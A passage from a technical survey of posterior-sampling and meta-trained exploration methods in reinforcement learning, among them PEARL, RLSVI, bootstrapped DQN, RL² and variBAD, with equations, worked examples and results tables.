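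An *encoder* network looks at each past transition $c_n=(s,a,r,s')$ separately and gives a Gaussian guess about $z$, with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$. PEARL multiplies these guesses together:

$$q(z\mid c_{1:N})\propto\prod_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal N(z;\mu_n,\sigma_n^2),\qquad \frac1{\sigma^2}=\sum_n\frac1{\sigma_n^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_n\frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

The product is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If two transitions give guesses of 0.9 and 1.1, each with variance 0.5, the combined belief has mean 1.0 and variance 0.25. The order of the transitions doesn't affect this belief, and in an MDP that order contains no information about the task.

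In a new task, the agent repeats these steps.

1. It draws $z$ from its current belief. Before it has any data, this is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. It follows the policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ for a whole episode with that $z$, as PSRL keeps its drawn MDP.
3. It adds the episode's transitions to its data and computes the belief again.

PSRL would have to plan for each MDP it samples. PEARL's policy network learned during meta-training how to act for each $z$, so in the new task the agent needs no planner and its network weights stay fixed.

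### How PEARL learns

PEARL builds on soft actor-critic, a method with two networks. The *critic* $Q(s,a,z)$ estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the *actor* is the policy. The critic's loss is the squared gap between its estimate and the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{critic}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q(s,a,z)-(r+\bar V(s',\bar z))\big)^2\Big],\qquad z\sim q(z\mid c).$$

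The bars mark quantities that the update treats as fixed. The actor's loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{actor}}=\mathbb E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s,\bar z)\,\Big\|\,\frac{\exp Q(s,\cdot,\bar z)}{\mathcal Z(s)}\right)\right],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and $\mathcal Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Minimizing it makes the actor prefer actions that the critic rates highly, while keeping some randomness. A third loss applies to the encoder alone:

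$$\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid c)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The encoder minimizes the sum of the critic's loss and a penalty for moving its belief away from the prior. Because of this penalty, the encoder stores only information that improves the critic's estimates.

The learned belief need not be a Bayesian posterior. Such a loss yields an approximate posterior if its first term is the log-likelihood of the data, but here that term is an error in predicted value, and the designer's choice of $\beta$ affects how wide the belief is. Rakelly and colleagues also tried training the encoder to reconstruct states and rewards, which is closer to inferring the environment itself, but the agent performed worse.

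Soft actor-critic is *off-policy*, meaning it can reuse data collected by earlier versions of the policy. PEARL trains the actor and critic on all its stored data, but gives the encoder only recent data, which resemble what the agent will collect in a new task. Performance dropped significantly when the encoder used the full history.

### PEARL's results

Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on six families of tasks with simulated walking and running robots, in episodes of 200 steps. In most families the agent had to discover which way to run, how fast, or to what place, and in one the robot's physical parameters varied. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less meta-training data than three earlier methods, and its final performance was 50 to 100% better in five of the six families.

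These results are mainly about efficient training. Off-policy learning is the main source of the data savings, and it is unrelated to how the agent explores a new task. The scores leave out each agent's first two episodes in a new task, so they don't measure reward lost while exploring. Two of the task families contain only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards.

A separate test depended more on exploration. A point-shaped robot had to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle and received a reward only when close to it. PEARL began to adapt after five episodes on average and outperformed an earlier method, MAESN, with about 1 million steps of meta-training compared with MAESN's 100 million. A version that replaced the random draw of $z$ with a single best guess failed to solve the task, which is good evidence that the draws produced the exploration. During meta-training, however,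 the agents received a reward at every step for getting nearer to the goal, because learning from the rare rewards alone was too difficult.

### Where PEARL departs from Thompson sampling

PEARL replaces Bayes' rule with a product of Gaussians that has no factor for the prior and gains a factor with every transition, even an uninformative one. Its variance can therefore shrink when the agent has learned nothing. Suppose the encoder gives each uninformative transition mean 0 and variance 200. After an episode of 200 such steps, the combined variance is 1, which correctly matches the prior's. After a second such episode it falls to 0.5, although the agent still has no new information. No fixed variance avoids this, because the right value depends on the number of steps.

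A Gaussian also can't rule out the middle of its range. If the robot has searched the centre of the semicircle, the goal may still be at either end, but a Gaussian wide enough to cover both ends also covers the centre. The encoder can avoid this only by giving the two ends similar codes, and it would then need to give similar codes to the remaining locations for every other set of places the robot might have searched.

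Zhang, Qian and Liu (2024) varied the training data again in *Memory Sequence Length of Data Sampling Impacts the Adaptation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. When a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal on a semicircle, a PEARL agent trained on recent data reached one test goal in all five episodes, while an agent trained on the whole history failed to find it. On a point-robot task with rare rewards, PEARL did poorly even with recent data, and its codes contained too little information about the goal's location. The paper describes no easier reward for meta-training on that task, which may be why its result is worse than the original one.

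An exact posterior depends only on the prior and on what the agent has observed in the current task, so changing how a network sampled its old training data could not affect it. This kind of failure therefore comes from PEARL's training rather than from Thompson sampling itself.

### Drawing a model from a Gaussian process

Without practice tasks, one option is to stay close to PSRL and draw a model of the environment. Suppose the next state is $s'=f(s,a)+\text{noise}$, with $f$ unknown. A *Gaussian process* is a prior over functions, under which the values of $f$ at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A *kernel* $c(x,y)$ sets how strongly the values at two points $x$ and $y$ are related, where each point is a state together with an action. After observing outputs $\mathbf y$ at $n$ points, the posterior mean and variance at a point $x$ are

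$$\mu_n(x)=\mathbf c_n(x)^{\top}(C_n+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf y,\qquad \sigma_n^2(x)=c(x,x)-\mathbf c_n(x)^{\top}(C_n+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf c_n(x),$$

where $\mathbf c_n(x)$ holds the kernel between $x$ and each observed point, $C_n$ holds the kernel between the observed points, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

Suppose an agent uses the common squared-exponential kernel with prior variance 1 and length scale 0.5, and has observed one almost noiseless output of 0.8. At a distance of 0.25 from that observation, the posterior mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.47. At a distance of 1, the mean is only 0.11 and the standard deviation is still 0.99. The agent has learned about nearby states without visiting them, but its posterior samples still vary widely farther away.

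Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, proved the strongest bound so far for PSRL with this kind of prior. For a known, bounded reward, Bayesian regret over $T$ steps is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{(d_s+d_a)\,\gamma_T\,T\log T},$$

where $d_s$ and $d_a$ are the numbers of dimensions of states and actions, and $\gamma_T$ is the information about $f$ that the agent expects to gain. One difficulty was that Gaussian noise can in principle push the state anywhere, and over an unlimited region the possible information gain grows in proportion to $T$. Flynn and colleagues show that, with high probability, all the states the agent visits lie within a distance of about $\sqrt{(d_s+d_a)\log T}$ from the origin. An earlier bound for Gaussian-process priors assumed bounded states and a smoother kernel, and contained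 a factor that grew exponentially with the information gain.

Experiments tested the result on a navigation task with two-dimensional states and actions, using four kernels that produce functions of different smoothness. Regret, averaged over 20 runs of 100 episodes with 20 steps each, grew at close to the predicted rates for all four kernels. The last column below follows from these rates.

| Kernel | Predicted growth of total regret | Increase in steps needed to halve average regret |
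|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (smoothest) | $T^{1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Matérn 5/2 | $T^{13/18}$ | 12 times |
| Matérn 3/2 | $T^{11/14}$ | 25 times |
| Matérn 1/2 (roughest) | $T^{9/10}$ | 1,024 times |

If the dynamics are rough, the agent learns little about neighbouring states from each observation, and no use of the posterior can make up for that.

Even this test needed approximations. The planner needs a single drawn function that it can evaluate anywhere, but drawing the values at $m$ points jointly takes about $m^3$ operations, or $10^{12}$ for 10,000 points. Flynn and colleagues approximated each function by a weighted sum of 1,000 random waves, so they could draw the weights once per episode and compute the function anywhere. For planning, they divided the state space into a grid. Both shortcuts work well in two dimensions, but a grid with only ten divisions per dimension would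 need $10^{17}$ cells for the robot arm. They also drew the true environments from the agent's own prior, so the test doesn't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

Other recent work samples the rewards and dynamics jointly, so that learning about one also informs the agent about the other. Bayrooti and colleagues published two such methods in 2025. According to Flynn and colleagues, the first adds optimism to the samples but has no regret bound, while the second has a bound only for environments without random transitions.

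### Drawing a neural model

Neural networks can model more complicated dynamics, but a full posterior over their weights is too expensive to compute. Fan and Ming (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling*, keep the posterior exact for the last layer only. They train a network to predict the change in state, and a second one to predict the reward. They then treat the outputs $\phi(x)$ of each network's second-to-last layer as fixed features and assume that the target is $y=w^{\top}\phi(x)+\text{noise}$. With a Gaussian prior of covariance $\Sigma_p$ on the weights $w$, the posterior is

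$$w\mid\text{data}\sim\mathcal N\big(\sigma^{-2}A^{-1}\Phi Y,\;A^{-1}\big),\qquad A=\sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\Sigma_p^{-1},$$

where $\Phi$ holds the features of all past transitions and $Y$ their targets. The agent draws $w$ at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. It then retrains the features, recomputes them for all its data, and updates the posterior.

The algorithm, MPC-PSRL, plans with *model-predictive control*. At every step, the agent tries several hundred action sequences in the sampled model. It keeps the best tenth, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this up to five times. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the next state.

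Fan and Ming compared the algorithm with PETS and MBPO, two methods that represent uncertainty with five separately trained networks. PETS needs to know the reward function. The table gives the average number of episodes before performance levelled off on two tasks with a seven-jointed arm.

| Task | MPC-PSRL | PETS | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, known reward function | 20.2 | 26.2 | 34.6 |
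| Pushing, known reward function | 146.6 | 193.4 | 209.4 |
| Reaching, unknown reward function | 29.8 | – | 54.2 |
| Pushing, unknown reward function | 151.6 | – | 225.0 |

MPC-PSRL and PETS use the same planner, so Fan and Ming conclude that the Bayesian posterior captures uncertainty better. That may be right, but unlike PETS, MPC-PSRL also keeps one model for the whole episode, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

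The method has two weak points as an approximation to PSRL. The posterior covers only the last layer, so it leaves out uncertainty about the features. If the network gives an unvisited state the same features as one the agent has visited a hundred times, the agent will be equally certain about both. The planner also looks only 25 steps ahead in episodes of 150. If the drawn model has a reward 60 steps away and none on the way there, the planner won't find it, and the agent won't go to check whether the reward exists. Fan and Ming note that this kind of planning may fail in tasks with more dimensions.

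They also gave a regret bound of order $H^{3/2}d\sqrt T$ for models linear in $d$ features, but Flynn and colleagues found a gap in the proof. The proof assumes that the true dynamics at each visited state still follow the posterior from the start of the episode. But which states the agent reaches depends on those dynamics, so reaching a state is evidence about them.

### Drawing a value function

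Another way to avoid planning is to draw the values of actions directly. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally. One draw of $Q$ is enough to choose every action in an episode, but applying Bayes' rule to $Q$ is intractable. *Randomized least-squares value iteration* (RLSVI) avoids this computation by borrowing a method from ordinary regression, where adding the right noise to the data and refitting gives an exact draw from the posterior.

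Suppose an unknown number has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent observes it three times with noise of variance 1, and the observations average 0.8. The posterior then has mean $2.4/4=0.6$ and variance $1/4$. If the agent adds fresh noise of variance 1 to each observation, replaces the prior mean with a random draw from the prior, and recomputes the posterior mean, the result has mean 0.6 and variance $(3+1)/16=1/4$, the same as the posterior.

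RLSVI applies this to values. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives the update for a value function with parameters $\theta$ and $h+1$ steps to go as

$$\tilde\theta_{h+1}=\arg\min_\theta\sum_t\Big(r_t+z_t+\max_{a'}Q_{\tilde\theta_h}(s'_t,a')-Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2+\frac v\lambda\lVert\tilde\theta^{p}-\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z_t$ is noise of variance $v$ and $\tilde\theta^{p}$ is a draw from a prior with variance $\lambda$. In states with plenty of data the noise averages out, and elsewhere it doesn't. Because each value depends on the value of the next state, a favourable draw for an unfamiliar state also raises the values of the states that lead to it, and the agent will travel many steps to get there. The algorithm must use the same noise for every $h$, since otherwise favourable and unfavourable draws would cancel along the way. The draws are no longer exact,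 because the maximum over actions makes the problem non-linear.

The standard test is a grid of $N\times N$ cells called *deep sea*. A diver starts at the top left and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. Each move to the right along the diagonal carries a small penalty, and only a diver who goes right every time reaches the chest in the far corner, which holds either treasure with a reward of $1$ or a bomb with a reward of $-1$. An agent that acts at random reaches the chest with probability $2^{-N}$ per episode, so for $N=50$ it needs about $10^{15}$ episodes on average. With a suitable set of features, RLSVI's learning time grew roughly as $N^2$.

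On a small version of the same test, with $N=10$ and a separate value for each state and action, exact posterior sampling (PSRL) had the lowest regret, followed by RLSVI and then the optimistic method UCRL2. Sampling values instead of models therefore loses some reward when an exact posterior is available, but RLSVI also works where PSRL is impractical.

RLSVI can fail if the designer chooses too little noise. In versions of deep sea with noisy rewards, some agents with $v$ set well below the true noise settled early on a poor policy and never opened the chest, so their regret grew linearly. Too much noise only slowed learning. A prior variance that was too small could also stop the agent from learning, while a very large one did no harm. The tabular version has a proven Bayesian regret bound of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ under suitable priors. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026)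 reports that later work added worst-case bounds and then tightened them by clipping the sampled values.

### Ensembles of neural value functions

RLSVI refits its values to all the data before each episode, which is too slow for a large neural network. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), an early paper on RLSVI, suggested approximating posterior draws for such networks with the *bootstrap*, a statistical method that fits the same model to many random resamples of the data. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into an algorithm that extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the values of actions in video games from the screen image.

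Bootstrapped DQN has $K$ output layers, or *heads*, on top of one shared network. Each head estimates all the action values. At the start of an episode the agent picks a head at random and follows it to the end. A random flag $w_k$, equal to 0 or 1, decides whether head $k$ learns from a given piece of data, and its update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,w_k\big(y_k-Q_k(s,a;\theta)\big)\nabla_\theta Q_k(s,a;\theta),\qquad y_k=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a';\theta^-),$$

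where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the parameters that keeps the target stable. (The experiments used a slightly modified target.) Each head learns from its own predictions about later states, so one that is optimistic about a distant state also becomes optimistic about the route to it.

Osband and colleagues tested bootstrapped DQN on chains of $N$ states with a small reward near the start and a much larger one at the far end. They counted an agent as successful after 100 episodes with the highest possible reward. A method that explores without planning ahead needs at least about $99+2^{N-11}$ episodes on average, which exceeds their limit of 2,000 once $N$ reaches 22. Only bootstrapped DQN did well on long chains. A version with the same network that picked a new head at every step did not.

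On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30% sooner on average than DQN, but its best scores were similar. Small rewards in these games are often on the way to large ones, so deep exploration matters less than in the chain.

The heads are only loosely related to a posterior. In the Atari experiments, every head learned from all the data, because the random flags had made little difference. The heads therefore disagreed initially only because their starting weights were random. Osband and colleagues were surprised that this was enough, and they warn that it won't work in every situation.

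A small ensemble also holds few hypotheses. In the hidden-goal grid, suppose ten members each start with one of the 21 possible goals, drawn independently. The probability that none has the right goal is $(20/21)^{10}$, or 61%. Exact Thompson sampling would eventually draw the right goal, but such an ensemble never could if its members stayed fixed. It would need 95 members to bring that probability below 1%. Retraining can change a neural network's predictions about places the agent hasn't visited, so a neural ensemble isn't limited to its initial guesses, but there is no guarantee that any new guess will be right.

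### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

*Langevin Monte Carlo* needs neither an ensemble nor a Gaussian posterior. It trains a network by gradient descent as usual but adds noise at each step:

$$\theta_{j+1}=\theta_j-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_j)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi_j,\qquad \xi_j\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $L$ is the negative logarithm of the posterior density and $\eta$ is the step size. With small steps and enough of them, $\theta_j$ becomes approximately a draw from the posterior. *Langevin DQN* (2020) uses a single network that evolves in this way, with a fixed number of updates per episode, and shows that it can explore the deep sea. A version with several networks did better there than bootstrapped DQN. Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable and Practical*, drew value functions with a similar method and matched or outperformed leading algorithms on several Atari games that are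 hard to explore.

This method can need many steps to reach the posterior. For a posterior with variance 1 and a step size of 0.1, the noise gives a variance of 1.05, which is close enough. But each step removes only a tenth of the gap between the current average and the posterior mean, so 59% of the old error remains after five steps, and it takes 22 steps to bring it below 10%. If the agent makes only a few updates per episode, its next draw will resemble the last one and won't fully reflect the new data.

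### How much a wrong posterior costs

According to *Priors Matter* (2025), an agent explores too much if its approximate posterior narrows too slowly, and too little if it narrows too fast. Narrowing too fast is usually more dangerous, because an agent that has stopped exploring collects no data that could correct its posterior.

Counting each result more than once would make an agent overconfident when rewards are random. For the two slot-machine arms in the first section, the exact posterior gave B a 1/3 probability of being the better arm. If the agent counted every result ten times, that probability would be only about 9%, and one more failure by B would lower it to less than 1%, compared with 20% under the exact posterior. The deep-sea comparison used the same trick to speed up PSRL, but it was harmless there because every action had a fixed result, so one observation was conclusive.

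Small errors can also matter if they persist. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) proves that, for any positive limit on the error, some approximate posteriors within that limit cause linear regret in bandits. Suppose an approximation leaves a 1% chance that the worse of two arms has a very high success rate, regardless of the data. The agent will then keep pulling that arm at least 1% of the time. If the arms' success rates differ by 0.2, its expected regret over a million pulls is at least 2,000, while the regret of exact Thompson sampling would grow only logarithmically.

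*On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020) gives an example in which an approximation error that shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$ with the number $n$ of observations leads to regret of at least order $T^{1-\alpha}$. An error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ thus allows regret of order $\sqrt T$, while logarithmic regret requires an error that shrinks about as fast as $1/n$. Few neural approximations come with a guarantee on how fast their error shrinks.

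These are worst cases, and large approximation errors can be harmless, for instance when they concern arms that are clearly bad. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* shows that adding some forced exploration can bring regret back to growing more slowly than time, even with large errors of certain kinds. In an MDP, however, forced random actions rarely reach distant states, as in the deep-sea example.

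### What a comparison with PEARL measures

Later papers on meta-training often use PEARL as their example of Thompson sampling, but PEARL's score depends on its encoder, how well its policy acts for each $z$, and its training data, as well as on its exploration strategy. An agent that outperforms PEARL may therefore still explore worse than exact Thompson sampling would in the same task. An agent that loses to PEARL may still do no worse than exact Thompson sampling, because PEARL explores less if its belief narrows too early, which is an advantage when little time remains.

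For the point robot on the semicircle, one could run exact Thompson sampling on a list of a thousand possible goals, as in the hidden-goal grid. Comparing its score with PEARL's would show how much of PEARL's shortfall comes from its networks.

Exact planning is infeasible for a four-legged robot, but PEARL's parts can still be tested separately. If the encoder receives plenty of data from the true task, $z$ should identify that task almost perfectly. If the robot still earns less reward than one trained on that task alone, exploration is not the cause, but a comparison of total reward would still count the difference against Thompson sampling.

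## When do agents trained for reward explore better than Thompson sampling?

An agent can learn to explore by practising on many tasks drawn from one distribution, a procedure called *meta-training*. In the version this section examines, the agent remembers everything it has done in the current task, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to increase its total reward over several episodes. The agent receives no bonus for exploring, but what it learns by exploring in the first episode can raise its reward in later ones.

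### What reward training aims at

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why such training aims at the Bayes-optimal policy. Each training run, or *trial*, starts with an empty memory and an MDP $M$ drawn from the task distribution $p$, and lasts for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{M\sim p}\Big[\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{KH}r_t\;\Big|\;\pi,M\Big]\Big].$$

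The agent never observes $M$, so its actions can depend only on the history $h_t$ of states, actions and rewards so far. Many tasks can produce the same history. Over all the trials that do, the next observation $o_t$ after action $a_t$ occurs with probability

$$P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)=\sum_M p(M\mid h_t)\,P_M(o_t\mid h_t,a_t),$$

where $p(M\mid h_t)$ is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the prior $p$. The trials therefore behave like the Bayes-adaptive MDP, and the policy with the highest $J$ is the Bayes-optimal policy for the prior $p$ and a horizon of $KH$ steps.

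The two-pull problem from the first section, with one known arm and one whose success rate is uniformly random, shows how this works without anyone applying Bayes' rule. If an agent tries the unknown arm first in a million trials, it receives a reward in about 500,000 of them. Arms with high success rates are overrepresented among those 500,000 trials, so a second pull succeeds in two thirds of them, which is the posterior mean. An agent that learns from these averages will repeat the unknown arm after a success and switch after a failure, as the Bayes-optimal policy does.

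Thompson sampling with the same prior can at best equal the policy that maximizes $J$. Whether a trained agent does better in practice depends on how close training gets to that maximum. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds the maximum very strong. The network must be able to represent the policy, and in the worst case the number of different responses it has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the trial. The result also covers only tasks from the training distribution.

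How an agent explores also depends on its training signal. Ortega and colleagues show that a network trained to predict the actions of experts who know each task, rather than to maximize reward, becomes a Thompson sampler.

### RL²: a recurrent network as the learning algorithm

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) proposed the simplest form of this training at almost the same time. At each step, a recurrent network receives the current state, its last action and reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It combines these with its *hidden state*, a list of numbers that serves as its memory, to choose an action. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same trial and resets between trials. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the network's weights over many trials.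 In a new task the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts only through its hidden state.

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with Thompson sampling in bandits whose success rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and gave Thompson sampling this true distribution as its prior. The table shows the average total reward of both methods, the greedy rule, and Gittins indices in six of their nine settings.

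| Arms | Pulls | Thompson sampling | Greedy | RL² | Gittins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 74.7 | 74.8 | 78.7 | 78.3 |
| 50 | 100 | 64.5 | 78.0 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| 5 | 500 | 402.0 | 380.6 | 401.6 | 405.8 |
| 50 | 500 | 427.2 | 402.8 | 438.9 | 463.7 |

RL² earned more reward than Thompson sampling in five of these six settings and about the same in the other. But with 10 or 100 pulls, the greedy rule also did at least as well as Thompson sampling, which explores too much when few pulls remain, so beating Thompson sampling in a short run is weak evidence of skilful exploration. The 100-pull results are stronger evidence, because RL² also clearly beat the greedy rule there and came close to Gittins indices.

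With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² scored well below an agent that used Gittins indices. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate that agent, it matched the agent's score, so the network could represent a better policy than the one it had learned from reward. The reward training may also have optimized a slightly different objective, since it discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which gives a reward 500 steps later less than 1% of its full weight.

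They also used random MDPs with ten states and five actions, in episodes of ten steps. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test with SNAIL, a network that can look up specific past steps instead of compressing them all into one hidden state. The table gives each agent's reward as a share of what an agent that knows the MDP would earn. A random agent earns 0.48. "Optimistic PSRL" is a variant of PSRL that favours possible MDPs with high value.

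| Episodes | PSRL | Optimistic PSRL | RL² | SNAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.665 | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.766 |
| 25 | 0.788 | 0.819 | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| 50 | 0.871 | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.908 |
| 75 | 0.910 | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.930 |
| 100 | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.941 |

In ten episodes, the agent gets 100 observations of an MDP with 450 free transition probabilities and 50 average rewards. It can't learn all of these, and Duan and colleagues think RL² gains by exploiting what it already knows sooner than PSRL does. Over 100 episodes, PSRL has time to use what it learns and overtakes RL². The Bayes-optimal policy would be at least as good as PSRL, so this reversal comes from imperfect training. SNAIL's better memory kept it ahead of PSRL even at 100 episodes, but not ahead of PSRL's optimistic variant.

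### VariBAD: a policy that receives the belief

RL² learns what to remember from the reward alone. Zintgraf and colleagues' method, *variBAD*, trains the memory separately to represent a belief about the task. The method has three parts.

The *encoder* is a recurrent network that reads the history $\tau_{:t}$ up to step $t$ and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian belief $q(m\mid\tau_{:t})$. The variable $m$ is a short code for the task, five numbers long in the grid experiment. The *decoder* takes a sample of $m$ and predicts the rewards and transitions of the whole trial. The *policy* takes the current state and the mean and variance of the belief as input.

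The encoder and decoder learn by maximizing, for each step $t$ of a trial of $T=KH$ steps,

$$\mathbb E_{m\sim q(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(\tau_{:T}\mid m)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\big\|\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

The first term is high when the code helps the decoder predict the trial, including steps the agent has not yet taken at time $t$. The second term penalizes changes in the belief from one step to the next, so the encoder updates the belief only when that improves the predictions.

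Predicting future steps forces the encoder to keep track of uncertainty. Suppose the agent in the hidden-goal grid has found three of the 21 candidate cells empty. A decoder that only had to reproduce the past could ignore the other 18, but predicting future rewards well requires giving each of them a probability of about 1/18 of containing the goal. In Zintgraf and colleagues' example, the decoder predicted no reward for visited cells and kept the others possible until the agent found the goal.

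The policy learns to maximize total reward, as in RL², and in practice its training doesn't change the encoder. This avoids conflicts between the policy's objective and the decoder's, and saves computation. In a new task the agent needs only the encoder and the policy. Without the decoder and its objective, variBAD would be much the same as RL².

PEARL's policy acts on a single sample from its belief, while VariBAD's policy can take its uncertainty into account, for instance by choosing a route that checks many possible goals.

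### The best route through the grid

In the five-by-five grid, from the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent matches an agent that knows the goal. VariBAD, averaged over 20 training runs, does so from the third episode, while posterior sampling needs six episodes.

The Bayes-optimal result is surprising at first, because 15 steps are too few to visit all 21 candidates. The first step always leads to a cell that can't hold the goal, so an agent can test at most 14 in the first episode. The following route achieves this, with cells given as column and row:

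(2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1), (5, 1), (5, 2), (4, 2), (3, 2), (3, 3), (2, 3), (2, 4), (3, 4), (4, 4), (4, 3), (5, 3), (5, 4).

The seven remaining cells are the upper part of the left column and the rest of the top row. They all lie on one shortest path from the start to the far corner. In the second episode the agent follows this path and reaches the goal as quickly as if it had known the goal's location, so it loses nothing after the first episode.

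This strategy earns 4.0 on average in the first episode, which is the best possible because no strategy can test cells faster. Over four episodes it earns 37.2, compared with 44.3 for an agent that knows the goal. Thompson sampling with one draw per episode earns at most 0.70 in the first episode, and nothing in the method makes it leave the remaining cells in a line that is easy to search.

Only four of variBAD's 20 runs learned an exactly Bayes-optimal policy, and none of RL²'s did. The others came very close, but in the second episode they did not reach every remaining cell by a shortest path. Reaching one of these seven cells two steps late loses the agent 2.2 in one trial out of 21, or about 0.1 per trial on average. That is 0.3% of its total reward, a difference that random variation between trials can easily hide during training.

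RL² also came close to the Bayes-optimal policy in this grid, so training an agent with memory for total reward was enough to beat posterior sampling without a separate belief. The belief did help beyond the training horizon of four episodes, when RL²'s performance fell and variBAD's didn't.

### Running robots

Zintgraf and colleagues also tested variBAD on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two of the four families of tasks, the robot had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. In the third it had to find the right speed, and in the fourth its physical parameters varied. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and they trained each method five times.

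VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, and variBAD almost matched a policy that knew the task. PEARL started to perform well only in the third episode. When the task was to run backwards, PEARL could spend its first two episodes running the wrong way.

Exact Thompson sampling (PSRL) would choose the wrong direction in the first episode half the time, but it would run the right way from the second, because 200 steps of reward are more than enough to identify which of the two possible directions is right. An agent that drew a new guess as soon as the posterior ruled out its current one could turn round within the first episode. PEARL's second bad episode therefore comes from how it samples and updates its belief.

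To gain their advantage, variBAD and RL² needed far more simulated training steps than PEARL. In the task with varying physical parameters, variBAD's performance declined in the second half of training, so Zintgraf and colleagues reported results from the halfway point.

### How close trained agents come in bandits

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on tasks where a strong reference strategy is available. They trained recurrent networks on four kinds of two-armed bandit, two with rewards of 0 or 1 and two with normally distributed rewards, in trials of 20 pulls. Over ten training runs per task, the trained agents earned almost the same rewards as an agent using Gittins indices. Their behaviour differed between runs early in training but converged.

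Gittins indices are optimal when pulls continue forever and later rewards are discounted, so they only closely approximate the best strategy for 20 pulls. In Duan and colleagues' ten-pull bandits, RL² earned slightly more than Gittins indices.

Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks compute what a Bayesian agent computes. They trained a second network to translate the trained agent's hidden state into a Bayesian agent's belief, which for rewards of 0 or 1 is the counts of successes and failures. An agent acting on the translated counts did as well. The translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the trained network also stores details that don't matter, such as the order of the results.

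Hidden states translated well into counts even in untrained networks, because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. The translation is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement in behaviour, which depended on memory. Agents that received only the last few steps did much worse.

Mikulik and colleagues showed that training for reward can bring an agent close to the theoretical target in small problems, where random actions already reveal everything the agent needs. They note that in more complicated tasks, the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may fail to reach it. Their study didn't include Thompson sampling.

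### Varying repetition, memory and foresight

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, examined what an agent needs to explore without a bonus. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, to estimate each action's value from the recent history in its input. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate. It learned from recorded sequences of random actions, a kind of training the next section covers.

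The experiments varied three settings. After each episode the task changed with probability $1/n$, so a task lasted $n$ episodes on average. The agent's input held between 32 and 1,024 tokens, the small units in which a language model reads text. A discount factor $\gamma_{\text{episode}}$, usually 0.9, set how much reward in later episodes counted during training.

The two tests were a three-armed bandit with one pull per episode and Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. An agent that reaches the goal after $t$ steps earns $1/t$. The scores below are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an agent that knows the task gets 1.

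| Average episodes per task | Bandit: ε-greedy | Bandit: Thompson sampling | Bandit: trained agent | Frozen Lake: trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

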